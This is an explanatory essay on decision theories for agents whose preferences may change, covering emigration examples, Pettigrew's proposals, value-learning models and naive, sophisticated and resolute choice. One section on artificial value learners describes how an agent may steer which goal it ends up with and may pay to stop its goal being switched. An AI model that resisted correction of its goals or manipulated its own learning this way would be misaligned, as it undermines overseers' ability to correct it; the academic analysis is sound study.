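# Decision theories for agents that expect their own preferences to change

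## What it means to expect a change of preference

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its standard form assumes that what the agent wants doesn't change. Suppose Rosa is deciding whether to emigrate. She cares more about living near her family than about independence. In the country she might move to, most people have the opposite priorities, and she knows that newcomers tend to adopt the local values. So if she goes, her preferences will probably change. Should she decide by the values she has now, or by the ones she would have after moving?

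The philosopher Richard Pettigrew contrasts deciding whether to emigrate with deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate that shares its title with one of his books. The umbrella decision depends on how likely rain is and how much the walker minds getting wet or carrying things, which the walker doesn't expect to change by the time they get home. Someone deciding whether to emigrate can't assume that their preferences will stay the same. Bricker had already observed in *Prudence* (1980) that a person's idea of the good at one time may clash badly with their idea of it at another.

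### Utility functions and the gap in the formula

Decision theorists start from preference, which is a comparison between two alternatives. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it wants A more, and is indifferent if it wants both equally. Theorists usually also require preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness means that for any two alternatives, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.

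A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers go to preferred outcomes. When an act could turn out in several ways, the agent needs some method of combining the numbers, and the orthodox one is expected utility: the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act *a* and possible states of the world *s*,

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(a, s)$$

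where *P(s | a)* is the probability of state *s* on the supposition that the agent does *a*, and *U(a, s)* is the utility of having done *a* in that state. A rational agent picks an act whose total is at least as high as any other's.

Suppose Rosa's job offer comes from a young firm that may thrive or fold.

| Outcome | Probability, given the act | Utility to Rosa today | Utility to Rosa after some years abroad |
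|---|---|---|---|
| Emigrate, firm thrives | 0.6 | 6 | 9 |
| Emigrate, firm folds | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Stay home | 1 | 5 | 3 |

By Rosa's current utilities, emigrating scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 and staying scores 5, so she should stay. By the utilities she expects to have later, emigrating scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 and staying scores 3, so she should go. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same probabilities and outcomes but different utilities. If Rosa knew that the firm would thrive, emigrating would score higher by both sets of utilities, but she has to decide without knowing that. The formula takes one utility function, and Rosa has two. Pettigrew (2018), in the manuscript of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, adds more candidates, including her past utilities and various mixtures of all of these.

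Utilities can be compared within a column, but not between columns unless someone supplies a common scale. So the 9 in the last column and the 5 in the one before don't show that she would be better off abroad. Multiplying a whole column by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't alter any choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't alter the weather. If we double the last column and add one, it becomes 19, 9 and 7, and emigrating then scores 15 against 7 and still wins.

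According to Oxford University Press (2021), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought a cost-benefit calculation was impossible in such cases, because it would have to rest on the mindset that the choice is going to change. Judging by the table, Rosa's problem is closer to the opposite, because she can do the calculation in too many ways.

One could object that there is no gap, because Rosa's utilities today already include whatever concern she has for the person she'll become, so she should just use those. The philosopher Sarah Moss pressed Pettigrew on this point, and he thinks the answer depends on what a utility function is. Some theorists take preferences among acts as basic and derive utilities from them. On that view, if Rosa prefers, all things considered, to stay, her utilities are whatever numbers rank staying highest, and nothing remains to decide. Pettigrew is a realist about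 utilities. He thinks they measure how much a person actually wants things and come before the choice. Rosa can then know how much she wants each outcome now and how much she'll want it later, and still not know what to do. This seems closer to what deliberating is like. A theorist who rejects it still leaves Rosa with a difficulty, since she can ask which preferences among acts to form.

### What counts as a change of preference

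Many apparent changes of preference are cases of learning. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of two lottery tickets. You don't care which one you get until you learn that the left-hand ticket has won. Then you strongly prefer it, because you wanted a winning ticket all along. This new preference is derived, meaning that another preference, together with a belief, justifies it. A preference is fundamental when none of the agent's other preferences grounds or justifies it. If Rosa no longer wants to move abroad because she discovers that rents there are double what she thought, only a derived preference has changed. Preference change in the strict sense is a change in what an agent wants that new information about the world does not explain.

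"Explain" needs some care here, because information can cause a fundamental change without justifying it. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The news changed this person's wants directly, without giving them any reason, given what they already wanted, to think less of parties.

The philosopher Richard Bradley has suggested dropping the idea of fundamental preferences, because even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on another, the chain would have to go on forever or loop back on itself. A finite mind can't hold infinitely many preferences, and a loop justifies nothing. It's odd, for example, to prefer philosophy to finance because you prefer thought to money, and thought to money because you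 prefer philosophy to finance. This seems right, but it shows only that the chain stops somewhere, not that the preferences where it stops ever change. Some economists hold that they don't, and redescribe every apparent change of taste as learning or a change of circumstances.

Appetites can also change while preferences stay the same. Pettigrew imagines that he enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays, and that on Monday a friend offers to bring him a tub on Friday. He should ask for chocolate, because he wants a pleasant taste on both days and only the flavour that provides it differs. One way to check such cases is to fix the outcome, including its date, and ask whether the agent ranks it differently at different times. Pettigrew prefers chocolate for Friday both on Monday and on Friday, so his preference hasn't changed. Pettigrew (2021) gives a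 contrasting example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At 1pm he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he has logged on he'll want to spend thirty. Logging on changes how he ranks ways of spending the same half hour, so this is a change of preference, even though it lasts only about half an hour.

Preferences can also be incomplete. Rosa might have no view about whether she would rather live in Lisbon or Porto, which isn't the same as indifference. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in Porto would make her prefer it, but if she has no view, it may not. If she later comes to prefer Porto, she has gained a comparison without reversing one. Strohmaier and Messerli count gaining or losing a comparison as a preference change too. These changes pose a different problem for the formula, because a single utility function gives every outcome a number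 and so leaves no pair of outcomes unranked. Theorists model incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions that disagree about Lisbon and Porto. Rosa forms a preference by discarding some of these functions, which overturns no earlier verdict. Losing a comparison is less straightforward, because the earlier Rosa had a view and the later one has none to set against it. Neither case is the direct conflict shown in the table.

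### Where the change comes from, and how sure it is

Some preferences change whatever the agent does. Fernando, a character in Pettigrew's manuscript, wants a tenth of his pension to go to charity, but knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have it. He can't prevent this change, so he has to decide whether to follow his present or his future wishes. Ageing also changes real people's preferences. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) describes an analysis of German panel data in which work values became less important over the life course.

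Whether Rosa's preferences change depends on her choice. If she stays, she'll go on preferring home, and if she leaves, she'll come to prefer life abroad. Either way she'll approve of her choice, so asking which option she'd be glad of won't help her decide. The same can happen with parenthood and other choices that change the chooser's preferences.

Philosophers often stipulate that the change is certain. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a blog post, the agent knows that its ranking of two acts will reverse in two hours. Emigrants know much less about how their preferences will change. Bardi and colleagues, in *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2014), studied people going through police training, university and migration. They found the clearest shift towards the values of the new setting among the migrants, whose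 lives had changed in the most ways at once. The police trainees already valued conformity more than the general population when they started, and they did not come to value it more over nine months of training. This finding counts somewhat against an example Pettigrew favours, in which a recruit becomes more conformist on the job.

A much larger survey provides similar evidence about migration, with qualifications. Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation*, analysed some 262,000 interviews from 27 EU countries, about 21,000 of them with immigrants. Immigrants who had spent a larger share of their lives in the host country were closer to natives of the same age and sex in how much they valued personal success, and order and conformity. On openness to change and concern for others, the gap was very slightly wider. But the survey did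 not follow the same people over time, and those who arrived as children or chose to stay may have differed from the rest all along. It is also unclear whether the changes last. *The New State That We Are Building*, a paper on authoritarianism, mentions two studies that followed migrants over time and found their values shifting, but in one of them the values had returned to their pre-migration levels at a two-year follow-up. Rosa should therefore treat her own change as no more than a real possibility.

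Expected utility theory can easily represent this kind of uncertainty. Rosa splits each state in two, so that "the firm thrives and my values shift" and "the firm thrives and my values don't shift" each get a probability. But the formula doesn't specify what utility she should assign to the outcomes in which her values have shifted.

### Selves, decision trees and dynamic consistency

Writers on the subject speak of Rosa's present and later selves, where a self is the agent at one time, with the preferences it has then. For most purposes, "her later self will object" just means that she will object later. Pettigrew, however, takes the idea of several selves fairly literally. In the Open for Debate post, he treats a person as a collective whose members take turns making decisions, and he names Hume and, on some readings, a Buddhist doctrine as forerunners.

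When choices come in sequence, theorists draw a decision tree. Each choice point is a node with a date, each option is a branch, and each path through the branches ends in an outcome. Suppose Rosa could come home after two years, with the firm's fate still undecided. At the first node, today, she stays or leaves. If she leaves, she reaches a second node two years later, where she returns or settles abroad for good. By today's utilities, leaving and then returning is worth 6, never leaving is worth 5, and settling is worth 4, as calculated above. By the utilities she expects to have at the second node, settling is worth 7, returning 5, and never having left 3. Her best plan by today's utilities is to leave and come back. But at the second node she will prefer to settle, and if she acts on that preference, she will have taken the path she ranks last today.

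An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out the plan it earlier judged best. Rosa is not dynamically consistent if she acts at each node on the preferences she has then. The plan can be conditional, so someone who intended all along to come home if the firm folded, and does so, is consistent. Preferences can also change, as long as the change doesn't alter a choice. If Rosa came to like life abroad more but still preferred home, she would fly back on schedule.

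Consistency can also fail just because time passes. Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365 days. After a year, the second choice becomes the first, and they'll want to switch. Economists usually rule this out by assuming exponential discounting, under which a delay of a given length reduces the value of a good by the same proportion no matter when the delay starts.

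### Judging a change and planning for one

Strohmaier and Messerli's model addresses whether it would be reasonable for Rosa to change, not what she should do if she expects to change. They give each preference a degree of commitment and each experience an intensity. An experience changes an agent's preferences only when its intensity exceeds her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up. In their example, Doyle and Paris both see a patient die, which pushes each of them towards physics with intensity 7. Doyle's commitment to medicine over physics is 6, so he switches. Paris's is 8, so she stays in medicine. Taken as a standard of rationality, the model implies that a student who dropped medicine over a paper cut would be making a mistake.

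Nobody in that story is planning, but suppose that a month earlier Doyle had to choose whether to take a hospital placement that he suspected might turn him against medicine. He might think the switch would be reasonable, or that it would be a failure of nerve. Either way, he would have to decide about the placement, so he would need to know which of his preferences should count. Decision theories for changing preferences are attempts to answer that question.

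Whether a change of preference is reasonable can affect how far a person defers to the new values in advance. Someone who expects propaganda to give them new values may see less reason to defer to those values than someone who expects to arrive at them by thinking. But even someone who is sure the change will be reasonable still has to work out how far to defer to the new values before they hold them.

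## Whether a fixed utility function always lies behind the change

If Rosa has only one utility function, and her years abroad will change only her circumstances or her beliefs, she doesn't need a new decision theory. The two columns in her table would then each show only part of that fixed function. Economists and philosophers have proposed several candidates for it.

### Stable tastes and finer outcomes

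Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. In their model, people want market goods only as a means to more basic things, which they produce from goods, time and skill. Someone who hears a lot of good music trains their ear, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation. Because appreciation now takes less time to produce, they consume more of it, with the same tastes as before. With heroin, each dose makes later doses produce less euphoria, so users who still want nearly as much euphoria need more heroin to get it. The model also explains why older people change their habits less when their surroundings change. They have built up more skill in the old ways and have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones. On this view, Rosa will learn the language, make friends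 and get more out of life abroad, by the standards she has always had.

The argument for this approach is that a change of taste can explain any change in behavior, so an economist who accepts that explanation stops looking for another. Ruling it out means the economist has to find a price, an income or a skill that changed. Stigler and Becker call appeals to taste "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down".

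This is good advice about method for economists, but Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis allows no direct proof. The method also requires economists to invent quantities that nobody observes, such as a person's stock of "euphoric capital". Heroin, moreover, acts on the brain, where one would expect a change of wants to begin. An economist who may add an unobserved commodity whenever tastes seem to shift has about as much freedom as one who may add a shift in tastes. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* treats fixed tastes as one option among several. In the first model, only new information changes preferences. In the second, the agent's prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can its fundamental desires.

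Another way to keep preferences fixed is to describe outcomes in more detail. "Living abroad" becomes "living abroad and loving it" and "living abroad and missing home", and Rosa can rank both today. This is often sensible. For instance, Pettigrew's ice cream preferences on Monday and Friday agree once each outcome includes a date. Rosa's case is harder because her present and later selves could also disagree about the more detailed outcomes. Today she may think a life in which she no longer misses her family would be sad, but later think it's the best thing that ever happened to her.

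A theorist can treat every apparent change of taste as learning which fine-grained outcome an option will lead to, but changes of taste don't seem to follow the rules of learning. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, point out that a learning agent must already have given some probability to every relevant outcome, so it can never meet a possibility it hadn't thought of. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, which makes it hard to explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences. And an agent that only learns has no reason to restrict its future choices, yet Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcoholism who won't enter a bar because he predicts that he'll want wine once inside. A theorist can accommodate these cases by adding more outcomes, but must then credit the man with beliefs and preferences about all of them, which seems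 psychologically unrealistic.

Some changes also look nothing like learning. An earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2011), mentions a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a poor person who grows rich and stops caring about poverty. The second case seems the better example, because the crash may have taught the businessman something, but the newly rich person still knows everything they used to know about being poor.

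### A fixed ranking over reasons

Dietrich and List's own proposal lets preferences change but keeps something fixed behind them. Every option has many properties, and at any time only some of these motivate the agent. Call the motivating ones *M*. The agent also has a ranking ≥ over combinations of properties, which never changes. It prefers option *x* to option *y* at least weakly when the motivating properties of *x* rank at least as high as those of *y*:

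$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

Their example is a choice of cakes. Suppose the fixed ranking puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", and neither last. When both properties motivate the agent, it prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If it stops considering health, it prefers the sweet one. Its preference has reversed, although the ranking is the same and it has learned nothing new about the cakes.

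This handles the man outside the bar very well, and a theorem supports it. The theorem applies to an agent that is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties, and whose preference between two options doesn't change when it starts to care about a property that neither has. Given a technical condition on which properties can motivate the agent together, a single ranking generates all the preferences it ever has. Dietrich and List add that one could call this ranking a preference over options as the agent perceives them. For example, someone who sees a café latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them until they notice a difference. On that reading, the agent's perceptions change but its fundamental preferences don't. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to decide between the two readings.

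It is unclear why the ranking should stay fixed. A person could have both sweetness and health in mind all their life and come to care more about sweetness at seventy. Under the model, some further property must have begun or ceased to motivate them. If theorists may always add such a property, the model excludes very little. Dietrich and List reply that it makes testable predictions once theorists limit which sets of properties can motivate an agent. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, the agent can sort options into at most eight levels. That is a fair reply, but it makes the fixed ranking a hypothesis about people that could turn out to be false.

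The ranking may not help Rosa either. Suppose that at home only closeness to family motivates her, and abroad only independence does. Her preferences at both times then fit a ranking that puts family above independence as well as one that puts independence first, so appealing to a fixed ranking behind them would not settle which of the two matters more, which is the comparison she needs.

### One value behind all the others

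Perhaps a single, very general value stays fixed. Pettigrew calls this the unchanging utility solution, and he thinks it's right about the ice cream, where he wants a pleasant taste all along. But no general value so obviously lies behind values such as conformity and self-direction. The best candidate Pettigrew can find is getting what one endorses at the time. The theory then scores a life by how far the person has, at each moment, what they want at that moment.

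The theory goes wrong in the case of Chinara, who wants to have written a novel but doesn't care for the process of writing. She knows that novelists tend to stop caring about having finished a book once they have finished it. So she will never have a finished novel while she still wants one, and the theory advises against starting. Yet it seems reasonable to spend years working towards something you value throughout those years.

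A second problem concerns Aneri, the police recruit whose values would come to fit her job. She could instead take a conservation post that suits her present values well. If police work would suit her new values even slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, the theory requires her to join the police, however much her values would have to change. The theory therefore gives no weight to what she cares about now. One could repair it by letting each self judge the whole life instead of its own moment, but that makes it a version of Pettigrew's own proposal, which averages the utilities of different selves.

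Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, a post defending the claim that human values are malleable, objects more generally that a theory doesn't explain changes in preferences if it can be adjusted to fit all of them. Suppose Garry comes to love poetry. Someone can always say that he wanted pleasure all along and has found a new way to get it. If a new fact conflicts with that explanation, they can say he wanted something more abstract. We also can't predict from the claim that Garry wants pleasure whether he'll take up jazz.

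Ammann's positive argument starts from the limits of human minds. People aren't born with a complete list of the situations they might face, so they sometimes meet one about which they have no values yet, and they have to acquire a value to form a view. Ammann rejects the objection that they held this value all along in latent form, because a latent value would have to develop in only one way. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state keeps violence down, depending on what happens to them. If both outcomes were possible, the child's values did not determine which view they would reach.

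The reply about latent values is stronger than the argument from novelty. A person who wants food that tastes good already has a standard for dishes nobody has invented, so a new situation doesn't always call for a new value. Ammann also counts refinements as changes, such as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading silence. Many people would call that learning what honesty requires. Still, it's hard to believe that every path a child might take leads to the same values, and one path that leads to different values is enough for Ammann's conclusion.

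### Deferring to better values

On two further solutions, ordinary wants do change, but something else has authority over them. In the first, that authority belongs to what a person wants to want. Pettigrew's Giang values only seriousness but would like to care a bit more about fun, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail will have that effect. On what Pettigrew calls the utility of utility solution, Giang should see more of Gail because his preferences about his own preferences favour it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit held a similar view.

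For Giang this is plausible. But second-order preferences can change along with first-order ones. Someone who is happy to be childless, and glad to feel that way, may become a parent who is happy to be one and glad to feel that way. Appealing to third-order preferences doesn't solve the problem, because they can change too. Pettigrew also asks why the higher-order preference should win when the two conflict. A person who believes it is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C has to give up one of these views, but logic doesn't determine which. Giang could likewise resolve the conflict by deciding that seriousness is fine.

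The other solution, which Pettigrew calls the one true utility solution, holds that wants are really opinions about what is valuable. Some outcomes truly are better than others, and how much a person wants an outcome is their best estimate of its true value:

$$U(a,s) = \sum_i P(V_i \mid a)\,V_i(a,s)$$

where each *V<sub>i</sub>* is a hypothesis about the true values and *P(V<sub>i</sub> | a)* is the person's confidence in it on the supposition that they do *a*. Ralph Wedgwood defends something like this. Its great attraction is that nobody worries about which of their beliefs to use in a decision. You use your present ones, after taking into account whatever you know about what you'll believe later.

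Effie, who is twenty, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is truly worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and a civilian's is worth 5. So she values enlisting at 5 and is indifferent. She expects that by thirty she'll be 90% sure of one answer or the other, and will value enlisting at either 8.2 or 1.8. Those values average to 5, which is already her estimate, so her present and future selves have no conflict to resolve.

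Cases in which a person can predict the direction of the change are harder. Fernando, who expects his wishes to move from charity to his children, could say that his later opinion will be a mistake and ignore it, as he'd ignore a belief he expects to get from magic mushrooms. His partner Franklin can't say that, because he now prefers health charities to educational ones, expects to reverse this by retirement, and thinks both views are reasonable. A believer in true values can tell him to treat his later opinion as evidence and ask how reliable it is. Pettigrew borrows a case in which ten people judge a question and exactly one, unpredictably, gets it wrong, so you start 90% confident in your answer. If one of the others, picked at random, disagrees with you, your confidence should fall to 50%, since each of you is equally likely to be the one who is wrong.

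So the solution works if its premise is true, but the premise is very strong. It requires a fact about whether physics is better than music, whether conformity is better than self-direction, and by exactly how much. That goes well beyond the plausible claim that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. Pettigrew finds it not credible, and it's easy to agree. If Franklin's preference for one charity isn't an estimate of anything, then learning what he'll want at retirement gives him no reason now to think that preference is wrong. His later self could still complain that his earlier self gave his wishes no weight.

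### Learning a goal and having it changed

Treating a change of goal as a discovery can produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose that two agents each judge their options by what they care about now, and that achieving the right goal is worth 10 and achieving the wrong one is worth nothing. The first agent is 60% sure that its goal is A and thinks it may be B. If it waits, it will find out, and the delay loses it nothing. It should wait, because waiting is worth 10 and pursuing A now has an expected value of 6. The second agent knows that its goal is A, but if it waits, there is a 40% chance that something will switch its goal to B, which it will then pursue instead. It should pursue A now, which is worth 10, because waiting has an expected value of 6. If it treated the possible switch as a discovery about its goal, it would wait.

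| Agent | Act on A now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, 60% sure that its goal is A | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 10 |
| Agent with goal A, 40% likely to be switched to B | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The learner should wait, and give up as much as 4 to do so if necessary. The other agent should act at once, and if it has to wait, it should give up as much as 4 to prevent the switch. An observer who sees only that each agent may end up pursuing B could not tell which advice to give.

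In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) generalise the learner's case by proving that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. This result applies to Rosa only if a few years abroad would refine her values rather than replace them.

Daniel Dewey's value learner, a 2011 design for an artificial agent, is a formal model of the first agent. It has a set of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each a probability of being the right one, given everything the agent has done and observed. *Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post about the design, illustrates it with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose success is worth 10, each place is equally likely, and finding out where the person is subtracts 1. By the drone's present mixture of goals, either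 destination is worth 5, so finding out first would lower the value to 4. The drone has to judge the plan by the goal it will have once it knows, which gives 10 − 1 = 9.

In this case a fixed utility function really does lie behind the change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the general formula, in which *h* is a complete history of actions and observations and each *R* is a possible goal, expressed as a utility function:

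$$R^{*}(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$$

*R\** scores each history by the goals the agent would think right given that history, weighted by their probabilities. Since *R\** assigns one number to every history and never changes, it is an ordinary utility function. The drone's goal was always to bring the sandwich to wherever the person was.

The same formula can lead to bad choices if the agent's plan can determine which goal it ends up with. Suppose the first of two plans achieves 3 by the standard of A and 9 by the standard of B, and leaves the agent with goal A. The second achieves only 2 and 8, but leaves it with goal B. The first plan scores 3 and the second 8, so the agent picks the second, which is worse by both standards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* shows that an agent of this kind can sacrifice all its possible goals with certainty. Dewey's agent avoids the problem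 as long as it can't deliberately make one of the goals more probable. Aneri's case is similar, since under the unchanging utility solution she should choose whichever option gives her the future values that are easiest to satisfy.

### What redescription leaves out

For any agent, there is a fixed utility function that reproduces its choices. It can be built from a list of what the agent would do in every situation it could meet. The function assigns utility 1 to each complete history in which the agent always does what the list says, and 0 to every other. An agent that maximises this function makes the same choices as the original, whether the original was learning, changing its mind or tossing a coin in private and following the result. So the existence of such a function is not evidence that anything in the agent stayed the same.

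A fixed utility function that matches Rosa's choices can still miss her wish to return after two years. Today she would most like to leave and come back, but she expects that once abroad she'll want to settle there, which she now ranks below never leaving. So she stays home. Someone with fixed preferences who ranks staying home first, settling abroad second and returning last would also stay home, and if they somehow found themselves abroad, they would settle, as Rosa would. But if an employer offered a contract that forced the emigrant to return after two years, Rosa would gladly sign it, while the person with the fixed ranking would refuse because it guarantees their worst outcome.

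A theorist can restore the match by treating "returning under contract" as a separate outcome and ranking it first. The model then predicts that Rosa will sign, but it leaves out her reason, which is that she doesn't trust her later self to come home. That may not matter to an economist who only wants to know how many people will sign. But Rosa can't use the model to decide whether to sign, because the theorist needs to know her decision before building it.

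## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Rosa stays home because she predicts that, once abroad, she won't want to come back. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, because she predicts the change in her preferences and allows for it. A naive agent would ignore the coming change, while a resolute agent would leave with a plan to return and keep to it, whatever it wanted by then. These rules are easiest to compare when less is at stake.

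### Five minutes on a website

Pettigrew's example of logging on to social media poses the same problem as Rosa's emigration. He most wants to spend five minutes on the site, but he would rather stay off it than lose thirty. Once logged on, he has to decide at 1:05 whether to leave. By 1:31 he will have logged off either way, and his original preferences will have returned.

| Time | His ranking if he logs on |
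|---|---|
| 1:00 | five minutes, then staying off, then thirty minutes |
| 1:05 | thirty minutes, then five minutes, then staying off |
| 1:31 | five minutes, then staying off, then thirty minutes |

A naive chooser plans as if his 1pm preferences will last. He logs on, meaning to leave after five minutes. At 1:05 he ranks staying for thirty minutes first, so he stays. He ranked that option last at 1pm and will rank it last again at 1:31.

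A sophisticated chooser starts from the last decision and works back to the first, a method called backward induction:

1. At 1:05 he can have five minutes or thirty. By his 1:05 ranking he'll choose thirty.
2. So at 1pm, logging on really means thirty minutes. He crosses out the five-minute visit, because he won't log off when the time comes.
3. That leaves thirty minutes or staying off. By his 1pm ranking he stays off.

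A resolute chooser picks the plan he likes best at 1pm, which is to log on and leave after five minutes. At 1:05 he would rather stay, but he logs off because that was the plan.

Sophistication saves him from the outcome he ranks worst at 1pm, but it also keeps him from one he prefers to staying off. At 1:00, 1:05 and 1:31, he ranks a five-minute visit above staying off, but he can't have one because he doesn't trust himself to end it.

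Now suppose the site changes so that every visit lasts thirty minutes. The sophisticated chooser stays off, as before. The naive chooser, who was about to log on for five minutes, now stays off too. By his 1pm ranking, he is better off without his favourite option, which he was never going to take. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, turn this into a test. They consider agents whose choices at each date fit some ranking, and prove that sophistication has only one observable consequence: how such an agent values a decision in advance doesn't depend on options that it wouldn't take when the decision came.

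### Strotz and consistent planning

The economist Robert Strotz gave the first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagines someone who has a fixed stock to consume over a period and picks the plan that is best by today's preferences. Strotz concludes that if this person can reconsider later, they generally won't keep to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected.

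The reason lies in how people weight future pleasures. Strotz might care about drinking champagne next September 26 because that is his birthday, or he might discount it because it is months away. A weight that depends on the calendar date stays put as the date approaches, whereas one that depends on distance changes. Let *λ(t − τ)* be the weight that someone at date *τ* gives to consumption at date *t*. They will keep to their plan only if their relative weights for any two future dates *s* and *t*,

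$$\frac{\lambda(t-\tau)}{\lambda(s-\tau)},$$

are the same whatever the present date *τ* is. Only a function of the form *λ(t) = k<sup>t</sup>* guarantees this, which is the exponential discounting described earlier. With any other discount function, the person is liable to what Strotz calls an "intertemporal tussle".

Strotz called someone who doesn't notice the conflict between their present and future preferences a spendthrift. Someone who does notice can restrict their future options, or can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz called this second strategy consistent planning, and later writers call it sophisticated choice. He suspected that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. His evidence was mostly everyday observation, such as resolutions set to begin next month and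 used cars sold with no payments due for two months.

Strotz also gave a formula for the consistent plan, in which the agent acts at each moment as if its current rate of discounting would apply forever. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, recounts how Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that the formula is wrong. A sophisticated agent has to consider what all its later selves will do, and their behaviour depends on the whole discount function.

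Pollak worked with logarithmic utility, under which an agent divides what it has among dates in proportion to the weight it gives each one. Suppose an agent has 120 units for three dates, and always gives the present a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of ½. At date 1 it plans to consume 60, 30 and 30. At date 2, with 60 left, it weights the two remaining dates 2 to 1, so it consumes 40 and leaves 20 for date 3.

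A sophisticated agent foresees this split. If it leaves *R* units, the next self will take two thirds of them, so at date 1 it maximises

$$\ln(120-R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}R\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{3}R\right).$$

The fractions only add constants, so the best *R* is still 60, and sophisticated and naive agents consume the same amounts. With other utility functions, the sophisticated agent may consume more or less at the start than the naive one, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It may consume more because it sees less point in leaving money to a later self who will spend it too fast.

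| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made at date 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| What naive and sophisticated agents consume | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A path that all three selves prefer to this | 58 | 39 | 23 |

The last row shows the same kind of waste as Pettigrew's case. Each self does better by its own weights if the first two take slightly less. But if the first self leaves 62, the second will take about 41 of it, so the first cannot bring this path about. Shefrin proves that such a path always exists under hyperbolic discounting, where weights fall steeply at first and more slowly later.

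### When backward induction has no answer

Peleg and Yaari proposed in 1973 that a person's successive selves are like players in a game. A consistent plan is then an equilibrium, in which no self would do better by choosing differently, given what the other selves do. In a short decision tree where no self is ever indifferent, backward induction finds the equilibrium.

Ties make this harder. If Pettigrew expected to be indifferent at 1:05 between leaving and staying, he couldn't predict which he would do. He might assume he'll break the tie in favour of his 1pm preferences, as Strotz's definition suggests, or, more cautiously, that he'll break it against them. When the options form a continuous range, there may be no best choice.

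Gul and Pesendorfer give a version of Peleg and Yaari's example. There are four dates, and each self counts its own consumption in full and all later consumption at half. The first self picks a number *g* between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − *g*. The second self can then either consume 0.4 and guarantee 1 unit at each of the last two dates, or consume 1 and leave the third self a choice. The third self could consume *g* at once, leaving nothing for the fourth self, or wait so that the fourth self gets 1.

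We work backward from the third self, which values waiting at 0.5, so it takes *g* if *g* is more than 0.5 and otherwise waits. (Ties go to the previous self's preferred option.) The second self gets 0.4 + ½ × 2 = 1.4 from the guarantee. If *g* is more than 0.5, consuming 1 is worth 1 + *g*/2, which is never more than 1.4, so the second self takes the guarantee. If *g* is 0.5 or less, the third self will wait, which makes consuming 1 worth 1.5, so the second self consumes 1. The first self prefers the guarantee, so it wants *g* to be above 0.5 but otherwise as small as possible.

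| *g* | What the second self does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | consumes 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | consumes 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.501 | takes the guarantee | 1.699 |
| 0.51 | takes the guarantee | 1.69 |

The first self has no best choice, because for any number above 0.5, a slightly smaller one is better, and at 0.5 the advantage disappears. If the third self broke the tie at 0.5 by taking *g*, the first self could pick 0.5 and get 1.7. But the second self would want the tie broken the other way.

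Steven Goldman proved in 1980 that an equilibrium exists whenever utilities are continuous. In his proof, as Shefrin describes it, later selves break ties to punish an earlier self that departs from the equilibrium. It seems odd for a person to plan on punishing their own past self. In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (1997), Asheim argues that consistent planning needs a stricter standard than the usual equilibrium for games played in sequence. This doesn't affect Rosa, who has three options and no ties, but it means that the instruction to predict one's later choices and allow for them isn't always complete.

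### The potential addict

Peter Hammond's 1976 example of the potential addict shows another peculiarity of sophisticated choice. The potential addict most wants to try a drug and then stop, next prefers to abstain, and least wants to become addicted. Once he has tried it, he will prefer addiction to stopping, and stopping to never having started. If he is sophisticated, he abstains, even though he prefers trying the drug and stopping to abstaining both before and after he tries it.

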